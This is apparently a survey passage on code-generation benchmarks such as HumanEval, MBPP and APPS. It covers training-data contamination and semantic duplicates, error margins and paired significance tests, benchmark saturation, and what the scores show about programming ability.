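It is hard to say how similar two tasks must be to count as semantic duplicates. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) grades overlapping tasks as functionally identical, nearly identical or sharing logic. Finding the largest number in a list is nearly identical to finding that number and its position. Printing the longest string in a list only shares logic with a task that must also break ties alphabetically. Two studies that use different definitions of a duplicate will report different amounts of contamination in the same data.

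### How copies reach the training data

OpenAI wrote the HumanEval tasks by hand, so most copies of them appeared after the release. For *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched public GitHub projects for each of the 164 prompts. Every prompt turned up at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many results were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset.

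Copies can also reach a model indirectly, because many developers train models on exercises that another language model wrote, and some of these closely resemble HumanEval tasks. Matton and colleagues found many equivalent pairs between HumanEval and evol-instruct, a popular set of 110,000 such exercises. When they added evol-instruct to the training of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on a new set of tasks didn't change.

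Benchmark tasks can also enter training data when people test commercial models, because the company that runs the model receives the prompts and may later train on a sample of its users' requests. Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial system parts of HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear. It still produced the exact reference solution, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Developers can also fit a model to HumanEval without training on it, by building several versions and releasing the one with the best score.

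Models could have seen some MBPP tasks even before the benchmark's release, because its writers could use internet references and nobody filtered out questions taken from websites. *MHPP* reports that a leakage-detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test tasks.

The APPS problems were all public before the benchmark existed, as were many solutions that contestants had posted on GitHub. APPS then released its collection of human-written solutions as a single download.

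### Why the counts differ so much

The first check found little overlap between MBPP's reference solutions and the models' training data. Austin and colleagues knew that simple tasks such as reversing a string must occur somewhere in that data. For each MBPP task, they looked for the training document that shared the most lines with the reference solution, ignoring lines that are common within MBPP itself. Only one or two lines matched for 91.5% of the tasks, and more than half of the lines matched for 32 of the 974 tasks (3.3%).

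Such a search easily misses equivalent code. For example, the line `total = total + x` doesn't match `s = s + x`. The result also applies only to these models, whose training data contained very little code.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for whole solutions to the tasks in two public datasets used to train other models. They searched the GitHub part of the Pile, a general collection of text, and the Python part of the Stack, a collection of open-source code. They first measured how many characters would have to change to turn each program in the data into a task's solution. They then ran the 500 closest programs for each task through a plagiarism detector for student code, which compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. They counted a task as seen if either method gave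 a perfect match.

By this standard, the Pile contained solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of MBPP, and the Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP. The Stack's creators had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching text.

These figures contain errors in both directions. In one case, the plagiarism tool gave a perfect score to a pair of functions even though one counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more and the other counts those that are zero or less. Riddell and colleagues also searched for only one solution per task, so they would have missed a correct program that used a different method, and they didn't search code in other languages.

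Siddiq and colleagues searched the programs that models wrote for copies of HumanEval's reference solutions. They found almost none in the output of StarCoder, SantaCoder and WizardCoder, which all build on the Stack. They also searched the Stack for OpenAI's original HumanEval dataset, using a tool from the Stack's creators, and concluded that these models were not contaminated. But Riddell and colleagues found 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions in the Stack.

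A model can learn from a solution without reproducing it, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Both checks could also miss copies. A search for the original dataset may not find similar solutions in other projects. The software that Siddiq and colleagues used on the models' programs needs at least five lines of code to detect a copy, and many HumanEval solutions are shorter. StarCoder passed only 3.5% of the time in their harness, so few of its programs could have matched a correct solution. Siddiq and colleagues did suspect contamination in GPT-3.5, which produced loose copies for 32 of the 164 tasks, but two people who write the same short function independently may also produce similar code.

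A low count of overlapping tasks is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Di and colleagues labelled 540 pairs of benchmark and training tasks by hand and tested three older detection methods on them. The methods found only 17% to 58% of the overlapping pairs, partly because the labels included pairs that share only their logic, which a strict method isn't meant to catch.

### Scores on seen and unseen tasks

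Riddell and colleagues also compared how well StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters that had trained on the Stack, did on tasks with and without a solution in its training data:

| Benchmark | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 64.5% | 22.6% | 30.5% |
| MBPP | 71.2% | 33.8% | 41.6% |

If the seen tasks were otherwise as hard as the others, seeing them beforehand raised each overall score by about 8 percentage points. But the seen tasks might be easier, since programmers write easy functions more often.

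Riddell and colleagues checked this with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which contained solutions to only 2 of the 104 MBPP tasks that StarCoderBase had seen. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of those 104 tasks and 19.6% of all the test tasks, so the 104 were not easier for a model that had mostly not seen them. This is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase on MBPP. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 tasks with a solution in the Pile also had one in the Stack.

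A model can fail a task even after training on its solution. StarCoderBase failed some tasks even though similar solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data. One of these tasks asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution just returns n − 1. Code like this is common, but little of it comes with a description that would help a model connect it to this task.

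### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of benchmark tasks. They covered a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. For each benchmark task, the researchers took 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets. One language model classified each text as a semantic duplicate or not, and a stronger one checked the flagged texts.

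They found at least one semantic duplicate for each of the 257 edited MBPP test tasks and for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems. APPS takes some of its problems from Codeforces, so the Codeforces figure is the closest available for APPS, but the share for APPS itself could be higher or lower.

False alarms are a concern when a judge examines hundreds of pairs per task. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the first judge's verdicts on MBPP pairs with their own labels and found that it wrongly accepted 5% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated texts more than 99% of the time. The second check should have removed many of these mistakes. About 90% of the MBPP tasks had a duplicate even when the researchers considered only the closest match, so false alarms can't explain most of the result.

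The presence of a duplicate in the training data does not show how much it would help a model. In a sample of 1,200 pairs of MBPP and training tasks, only 2.2% matched nearly word for word. Another 28% had the same task in different words or in another programming or human language. In 23%, the training task was a more general version of the MBPP task. The largest group, 43%, had different problems with the same underlying algorithm.

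Some of the pairs are very close. The researchers matched the task of calculating a sphere's volume with a one-line C++ function that does the same, though it has a bug because C++ rounds 4/3 down to 1. Other pairs are more debatable. One MBPP task gives a string of 0s and 1s and asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any unbroken stretch. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both, but the programmer must first realise that each 0 should count as +1 and each 1 as −1, so a model that could solve the second task could still fail the first.

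### What training-data filters miss

Developers usually try to remove benchmark tasks from the training data. A common filter discards text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test task. Since an MBPP description has about 16 words, a copy with one word changed near the middle passes the filter.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicate pairs they had found. Together, the filters removed 0.57% of the MBPP pairs and 10.87% of the Codeforces pairs. The two filters designed to compare code each removed about 0.2% of the MBPP pairs, more than the filters that look for shared runs of words.

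The 0.57% figure probably understates how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and may have removed many of the easily caught copies before the search began. Still, it shows that running more filters of this kind would remove few of the remaining copies. Even exact copies can remain after filtering. The researchers found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, a mistake that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

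### Training on half of MBPP

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split 420 MBPP tasks into two halves and fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on one half. In one run, they used exact copies of the tasks. In another, they used semantic duplicates, for which Claude Opus 4.5 had reworded the descriptions and written different solutions. They then tested the model on the original tasks from both halves, and on HumanEval as a control:

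| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar exercises that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies mostly helped with the tasks the model had seen, as expected from memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped almost equally with the seen and unseen halves. A benchmark score can therefore rise on tasks that have no copy in the new training data, so deleting the copied tasks wouldn't fully correct for this. However, the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half may be partly chance, since each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

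The researchers call gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones shallow generalisation. They saw this with murder-mystery puzzles, where training on duplicates of half the puzzles raised scores on both halves by about 20 points but left scores on a related benchmark unchanged. In the code experiment, scores on the control benchmark, HumanEval, rose by 11.7 points, more than on either half of MBPP. The paper describes this as surprising.

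The model may have learned something general about writing short Python functions. Or MBPP and HumanEval may share so many exercises that a duplicate of an MBPP task is often close to a HumanEval task too. The training solutions might also explain the result, because Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than Olmo 3, wrote them and had to put an explanatory comment above each line of code. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

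The last row of the table is meant to show that similar exercises don't help unless they are duplicates. The comparison is less convincing because those exercises came from a dataset that Olmo 3 had already trained on, so the model probably had little left to learn from them.

Half of a benchmark is also an unrealistically large amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that each MBPP task has roughly four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. In a further experiment, they used this rate with the murder mysteries instead of code. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than they did after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, about half of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse late in training.

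### Reasons to worry less

Overlap can arise without anyone cheating. Matton and colleagues note that there are only so many short, self-contained exercises, and that large synthetic datasets may cover most of them. Di and colleagues leave out trivial tasks, such as basic arithmetic and simple list operations, because these appear in every tutorial. This removed 18.61% of the pairs they would otherwise have reported, but many of the overlapping tasks aren't trivial. Even if no one cheated, a score on familiar exercises can't show how well a model handles unfamiliar ones.

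Another reply is that people learn from similar exercises too, and a student who practises with lists before an exam about lists isn't cheating. The rise in HumanEval scores after training on MBPP duplicates fits this view, since the practice seems to have helped on a different benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues also consider that developers could add all common tasks to the training data, and that models might then be useful even if their generalisation were shallow. They accept this as a valid goal, but think researchers should then state openly that training and test data are no longer separate. It is unclear how far such practice helps with new kinds of task. The murder-mystery results suggest that it may not help much, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, so a small improvement would be hard to see.

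A third argument is that GPT-4 did far better on introductory APPS problems than on competition problems, even though solutions to both are public. If it were only reciting solutions, the gap might be smaller. Similarly, Olmo 3 solved fewer than half of the MBPP tasks before the fine-tuning, even though its training data contained a semantic duplicate of each one.

These results rule out pure recitation, but not a substantial contribution from memory. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data. Scores would then fall with difficulty even if much of a model's success came from having seen the problems in training. Hard problems also tend to have longer solutions, which are harder to memorise.

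### New, private and rewritten tasks

The most direct remedy is to test models on tasks that did not exist when they were trained. For a benchmark called LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), Matton and colleagues had experienced competitive programmers write 161 new tasks in the style of HumanEval. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposed tasks because they were unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. Here are the pass@1 scores of four models:

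| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 63% | 53% | 20% |

The drops can't all be due to contamination, because the writers had to come up with tasks that a strong model could not solve. Changes in the models' ranking are a little more informative. Mistral Large had the highest HumanEval score of the 28 models in the study but came fifth on LBPP. Contamination may have raised its HumanEval score more than it raised other models' scores, or Mistral Large may just have been worse at harder tasks. A fairer test would use new tasks that are as difficult as the old ones.

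Matton and colleagues published LBPP so that others could inspect it, knowing that it would eventually leak as HumanEval had. LiveCodeBench avoids this by adding new contest problems over time. Because each problem has a date, researchers can test a model only on those published after its training data ends. The set of usable problems shrinks with each new model, so new ones must keep being added, and the method depends on developers giving accurate dates for their training data. A new problem can also be a semantic duplicate of an old one. Scores from different periods may differ because the problems became harder or easier. Contest problems also can't replace MBPP's simple, literal tasks.

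A live contest is the strictest version of this test. The AI system Ultra-CC outscored the best human contestant at the 2026 IOI on problems that had only just been released. The strongest systems can therefore solve very hard problems without having seen the solutions. But this result doesn't measure how much memorization contributes to any particular model's score on the three older benchmarks.

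Another option is to keep the tasks private. *MHPP* introduces 210 new problems but withholds the tests and reference solutions. Researchers submit their models' programs and get back only a report of the results. GPT-4o scored 91.0% on HumanEval and 51.1% on these problems, but they too were designed to be harder. Outsiders can't study the failures on a private benchmark or find its faulty tests, and both HumanEval and MBPP needed many corrections to their tests. The tasks also don't stay fully private, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the task descriptions.

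Rewriting existing tasks takes less work than inventing new ones, but a reworded task means the same as the original, so a model that has learned the original may still have an advantage. When Siddiq and colleagues corrected the wording and formatting of the HumanEval prompts, the number of tasks for which GPT-3.5 produced a loose copy of the reference solution rose from 32 to 42. Larger changes, such as new rules or a different goal, make a remembered solution less useful. They can also change how hard the task is, so a lower score could reflect extra difficulty instead of the loss of a memorised answer.

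## How much a difference between two scores means

A model that solves 150 of HumanEval's 164 tasks scores 91.5%, and one that solves 147 scores 89.6%. Whether this difference shows that the first model is better depends on how much the scores would vary by chance if the test used other tasks of the same kind, or if the same models wrote new programs.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a model writes one program per task and passes with probability p, averaged over all tasks of this kind. Each task contributes 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. The variance of one result, its average squared distance from p, is

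p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over N independent tasks divides the variance by N. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

About 95% of the time, the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a score of 90% on HumanEval, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) = 0.0234, so the margin is 4.6 percentage points either way. These are the margins for the task sets that researchers commonly use, in percentage points:

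| Task set | Tasks | One task is worth | Margin at 50% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 | ±7.7 | ±4.6 |
| MBPP, edited test tasks | 257 | 0.39 | ±6.1 | ±3.7 |
| MBPP, original test tasks | 500 | 0.20 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| APPS, sample of 300 | 300 | 0.33 | ±5.7 | ±3.4 |
| APPS, full test half | 5,000 | 0.02 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |

Halving a margin takes four times as many tasks. The formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. For 162 of 164 tasks solved, it gives 98.8% ± 1.7, a range that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for scores near 0% or 100%, runs from 95.7% to 99.7%.

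*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. In the paper's example, two models score 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval, with standard errors of about 3 points each. The gap is about five tasks, and chance could easily produce it.

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. No such pool exists for HumanEval, so the margin estimates how much a score might change on a hypothetical second set of 164 tasks by the same writers. It doesn't cover errors from contamination or the harness, which can be larger. In *dQwen3.5*, changing the harness moved two models' scores by more than 13 points.

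### Noise from the tasks and noise from the programs

A score varies for two reasons. Another set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and the same model might have written different programs for the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = variance of p_i across tasks + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

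Here p_i is the model's chance of passing task i. For three HumanEval tasks that Codex passed with probabilities of 0.90, 0.17 and 0.005, the first term is 0.151 and the second is 0.079. Their sum is 0.230, which equals p(1 − p) when p is the mean probability, 0.358. Sampling programs therefore accounts for about a third of the variance, and differences between the tasks account for the rest.

If the model writes k programs per task and the score is the average pass rate, the second term shrinks and the first stays the same:

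SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / k) / N)

Greedy decoding may remove most of the variation between the programs a model writes for a task. But even a model that always writes the same program for a task has data noise, because its score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. That noise matters to anyone using HumanEval's 164 tasks to estimate how well a model writes short functions in general, though not to someone who cares only about those tasks.

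Some researchers run the whole benchmark a few times and report how much the totals differ. This measures only prediction noise, and measures it imprecisely. In a simulation that Wang describes, with 100 tasks and five runs, estimating the noise from individual task results gave about 1/500 of the variance of an estimate from the five totals. Ouyang and colleagues showed in 2023 that ChatGPT could write different programs for the same prompt, but they studied models that are now obsolete.

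### Comparing models task by task

The usual way to test a gap between two scores is to combine their standard errors, which gives a margin about 1.4 times as large as for one score. For two models near 90% on HumanEval, that margin is about 6.5 points. This method ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the gap between them.

A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. Suppose model A solves 148 tasks and model B solves 140, a gap of 4.9 points. The totals are compatible with very different results:

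| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by both | 140 | 130 |
| Solved only by A | 8 | 18 |
| Solved only by B | 0 | 10 |
| Solved by neither | 16 | 6 |
| p-value from the totals | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| p-value from the paired test | 0.008 | 0.18 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The paired test in the table, the sign test, treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Eight heads in a row are unlikely, but 18 heads and 10 tails are not unusual. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, likewise explains that the more closely two models' results correlate question by question, the smaller the error in the gap between their scores.

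Results like Case 1 are rare in practice. *Eval-Arena* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared thousands of pairs of models task by task and found that in every pair, even the better model failed some tasks that the other solved. Models with similar scores disagreed on roughly 20 tasks or more. With 20 disagreements, the split has to be at least 15 to 5 to be significant, which is a gap of 6.1 points on HumanEval.

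The project's summary table gives two thresholds for each benchmark. No gap below the first was significant for any pair of models, and every gap above the second was:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest significant gap | Largest gap that was not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| MBPP | 378 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Models separated by smaller gaps than these can rank in the wrong order. In some series, including Claude 3, a larger model scored below a smaller one on HumanEval+, while on MBPP+ larger models scored higher in every series. *Eval-Arena* attributes the difference to MBPP+ having more tasks, even though HumanEval's tasks are better written.

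Wang later extended the method to more than 100,000 pairs of models and measured the two kinds of noise separately wherever a model had answered each question several times. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

The margins in the first table are therefore also rough estimates of the smallest significant gap between two models tested on the same tasks. For scores near 90%, that gap is roughly 4.6 points on HumanEval and 2.6 points on MBPP's 500 test tasks.

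Wang explains the rule by how difficulty varies across tasks. If two equally good models each pass a task with probability u, the difference between their results on it has variance 2u(1 − u). In Wang's data, u roughly follows a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), meaning that models nearly always pass many tasks and nearly always fail many others. The average of 2u(1 − u) is then p(1 − p), half what it would be if the models had attempted different tasks.

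The other main finding is that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so drawing several programs per task helps a lot. For two typical models near 50% on HumanEval, Wang gives these minimum significant gaps:

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Compare totals, one program per task | 11 points |
| Compare totals, averaged over many programs | 8 points |
| Compare task by task, one program per task | 8 points |
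| Compare task by task, averaged over many programs | 2 to 4 points |

Which of the two kinds of noise is larger depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict what short Python functions do, data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. Comparing their total scores showed no meaningful difference. The paired comparison put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

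Wang acknowledges that averaging over enough programs makes even a one-point gap statistically significant if it is consistent across tasks. Researchers still have to decide whether a gap that small matters.

Testing many methods at once also produces false discoveries. Kadam (2026), *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared 66 published techniques for improving the quality of generated code with a simple baseline, which draws several programs and keeps the one that a ranking method places first. Only one technique beat the baseline by a margin outside the 95% interval. If all 66 had been as good as the baseline, chance alone would have produced one or two such wins.

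### HumanEval scores from 2021 to 2025

OpenAI reported 28.8% for Codex in 2021. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the code and results that the company published alongside its later models, continues the record:

| Model version | HumanEval | System message |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview (November 2023) | 83.7% | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 88.2% | The same |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 91.0% | The same |
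| gpt-4.5-preview-2025-02-27 | 88.6% | The same |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 94.5% | The same |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort (April 2025) | 99.3% | None |

None of these prompts contained worked examples. The Codex model, by contrast, only continued the text of the task. The rise in scores since 2021 is far too large to be noise, but many of the individual steps are small enough to be. GPT-4.5 scored 2.4 points below GPT-4o, a difference of about four tasks, although it did much better on a test of difficult science questions (69.5% against 49.9%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (92.0%) and Llama 3.1 405B (89.0%) also scored too close to GPT-4o to tell which model is better. OpenAI copied those two scores from other reports and marked the prompts "unknown".

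A statistically clear gap can also be misleading. The reasoning model o3 scored 88.4% at high effort, 10.9 points below the smaller o4-mini. This is well outside the margin, yet o3 did slightly better on the science questions and on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI doesn't explain the result. The harness may have mishandled the format of o3's answers, as may have happened when Jadhav and colleagues gave o3-mini a plain prompt.

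MBPP has fewer published scores. OpenAI's table doesn't include it, and in 2024 Matton and colleagues measured only 80% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, puts leading models at 95% or more on both benchmarks by 2024–2025, but its most recent points for both are estimates because no single published score exists.

OpenAI stopped adding new models to its table in July 2025. Kadam's review of research up to October 2026 lists Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE as the coding benchmarks reported most often in the leading model launches of 2026. Both test agents on longer tasks, Terminal-Bench in a command line and DeepSWE in existing software projects. Kadam describes HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as "legacy anchors", useful only for comparison with earlier work, and puts SWE-bench Verified in the same group.

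### When a benchmark can no longer rank the best models

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. A new model can improve only on the tasks that the old one failed. If it solves five of those and fails none that the old one solved, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.06, so a significant improvement requires at least six. Once a model has solved 159 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (97.0%), no other model can be significantly better with one program per task. On MBPP's 500 test tasks, the limit is 495 (99.0%).

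Faulty tasks may make a benchmark stop being useful even earlier. *Eval-Arena* argues that saturation depends on whether the remaining tasks still carry information, not just on the score. In 2024, six HumanEval tasks (3.7%) and 36 MBPP+ tasks (9.5%) were still unsolved by any model in its data. These tasks may be hard, or they may be impossible for any reasonable program to pass.

Scores near the maximum also have more room to fall than to rise. Kadam tested ten techniques for making code more readable, faster or more secure. On the two models that did best without any of these techniques, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. On contest problems released after the models' training data ended, no technique changed the share of correct programs by more than the 95% interval. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which is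 probably contaminated. If the models had memorized some of the answers, new instructions may have disrupted their recall more than their ability to program.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers retire saturated benchmarks too early. Using CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific papers' results from their code, they show that a benchmark can still reveal differences in reliability, cost or how well agents work with people after accuracy levels off. Some of this applies to HumanEval, since two models with the same pass@1 may differ in how consistently they solve each task. But HumanEval's short functions leave less to study than an agent's long series of actions.

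### Small and partly trained models

Developers of smaller and experimental models still use both benchmarks. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports them for models with about 8 billion parameters but adds *MHPP* to separate the stronger models. The pretraining study *daVinci-LLM* (2026) also uses both. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (September 2026) draws 32 programs per task on each, which removes nearly all the prediction noise.

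Cost is one reason. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) ran seven models on all of HumanEval and the 257 edited test tasks in MBPP, and let the models try to repair programs that failed. Running the Gemini models cost less than $20 in total, including early debugging, and the open models ran on a free service.

Another reason is that weaker models score far below the maximum. The four models re-tested in *dQwen3.5* scored 25.0%, 33.5%, 44.5% and 65.9% on HumanEval with the same harness. By Wang's rule, all the gaps between these scores are significant. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), from October, describes a model that solved 12.0% of HumanEval+ and 21.1% of MBPP+ before its reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers then tested its coding every 1,000 training updates, which would be slow and expensive with a benchmark of long agent tasks.

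The benchmarks don't work equally well at every size. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how well 30 benchmarks separate models during development. Their signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's average score. Their noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints, also divided by its average. The ratio of signal to noise was:

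| Model size (parameters) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.64 | 3.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion | 6.25 | 7.18 | 5.09 | 3.60 |
| 13 billion | 5.18 | 8.47 | 4.52 | 4.72 |
| 32 billion | 3.19 | 3.34 | 3.57 | 2.94 |

All four benchmarks distinguish models best at 7 or 13 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, the standard deviation of a single model's MBPP score across checkpoints was larger than the gap between the best and worst models. At 32 billion the noise was much lower, but the models' scores were also closer together. HumanEval+, with its extra tests, has a higher ratio of the gap between models to the noise than HumanEval at every size, while MBPP+ improves on MBPP only at 13 billion.

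These ratios are rough, because the signal depends on only two models in each group, and a group can be as small as eight. The noise measure also excludes variation from the choice of tasks, since every checkpoint attempts the same ones. *Eval-Arena* includes that variation and compares models of different sizes, which may be why it finds a higher signal-to-noise ratio for MBPP (1.98) than for HumanEval (1.12), while Heineman and colleagues find the opposite at three of the four sizes.

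For very small models, Heineman and colleagues got better predictions by measuring how much probability a model gives to the reference solution, in bits per byte of text, than by running its programs. They used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better model with a billion parameters. Predictions based on pass@1 were right 74.3% of the time for HumanEval and 68.3% for MBPP, where guessing would give 50%, while those based on bits per byte were right 95.7% and 95.3% of the time. However, the pass@1 predictions were checked against the larger models' pass@1, and the bits-per-byte predictions against their bits per byte. A model that solves almost no tasks can still get better at predicting correct code, so its bits per byte can improve long before its programs start to pass.

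## What the scores say about programming ability

If every test were sound and every task new to the model, a score near 100% would mean that the model's programs were correct and that it had worked them out itself. Whether this showed that the model can program would still depend on how much of programming the tasks cover.

### What a perfect score would show

A perfect score on HumanEval would show that a model can turn a precise description of a short function into working Python. Each function stands alone, and Siddiq and colleagues class the tasks as exercises that need only Python's standard library.

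This skill doesn't automatically extend to harder functions in the same format. GPT-4o did much worse on *MHPP*, whose problems cover seven kinds of difficulty, than on HumanEval. Its pass@1 was 60.1% on problems that define new rules, 46.1% on those with many steps or constraints, and 36.3% on those that need a shortcut from mathematics or game theory. Its HumanEval score alone doesn't indicate which kinds it would do worst on.

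A perfect MBPP score would show that a model knows common Python idioms and can pick the right one from a one-sentence request and three examples. Siddiq and colleagues classify MBPP even more narrowly, as tasks that need no imports. That is slightly too narrow, since some MBPP tasks ask for regular expressions, which require Python's `re` module.

A high score on APPS would support a much broader claim about programming ability than one on HumanEval or MBPP, because the model often has to devise an algorithm before writing code. Hendrycks and colleagues write that doing well on APPS would indicate an ability to use data structures and programming techniques flexibly, interpret diverse task descriptions, follow instructions and "understand human intent".

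The claim that APPS tests knowledge of data structures and techniques is reasonable. The problems come from several websites, some involve trees or graphs, and a program with a poorly chosen method will be too slow if the tests include large inputs. The claim that APPS tests understanding of human intent is much weaker. One problem gives a list of citation counts and asks for the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. The problem text defines the term, describes the input and gives an example with its answer. If a colleague asked for "the h-index on every researcher's profile page", a programmer would have to find out where the citation data are, whether preprints count and what to show for someone with no papers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their problem texts as self-contained, so there is little intent to work out.

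"Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" compares the benchmark to the way companies assess software developers. Algorithm puzzles can work as a shortcut in interviews because a candidate who solves them has usually also learned to read and debug other people's code. A model can train on huge numbers of puzzles without practising the rest of the job, so solving them is weaker evidence of programming ability in a model than in a person.

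### What the tasks leave out

None of the three benchmarks requires a model to change an existing codebase, find a bug in someone else's program, use a large outside library or write in a language other than Python. The task descriptions are supposed to be complete, so the model never has to deal with unstated requirements. The tests don't check whether the code is secure or whether another programmer could maintain it.

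Newer benchmarks cover some of these gaps. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that require calling library functions, with solutions about ten lines long. MultiPL-E translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 programming languages, which gives 10,678 tasks. These sizes come from a survey table in *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Each benchmark widens the test in only one way. Doing well on MultiPL-E in all 18 languages would show that a model can use them, but only for short, separate exercises.

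### From functions to whole projects

PolyCodeEval, from October 2026, varies the size of the task. Yang and colleagues took 58 open-source projects in Python, Java, Go, C++ and JavaScript and removed a function, a file or all of the code. The model had to write the missing part, and the harness then built the project and ran its tests. The table gives the share of tasks on which the project built and passed every test:

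| What the model writes | Tasks | Average length | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 2,324 | 29 lines | 48.8% | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| One file | 150 | 898 lines | 55.3% | 57.3% | 76.7% |
| A project, given an outline of its files | 58 | 2,464 lines | – | – | 31.0% |
| A project, given only a description | 58 | 2,464 lines | – | – | 22.4% |

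A model working "alone" saw only its prompt. GPT-5.4 had the best result for functions when used with RepoCoder, a method that searches the project for related code and adds it to the prompt. It also had the best result for files when run in Codex, an agent that can read the rest of the project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result for whole projects when run in the agent Claude Code. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures understate what the best systems can do now.

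Leading models could already solve nearly all of HumanEval in 2025, so an inability to write functions is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 failed half of these. Many of its failures came from code that didn't fit the project. The project failed to build in 36.5% of cases with GPT-5.4's function in place, and this fell to 14.6% with RepoCoder. HumanEval can't detect such failures because its functions aren't part of a larger project.

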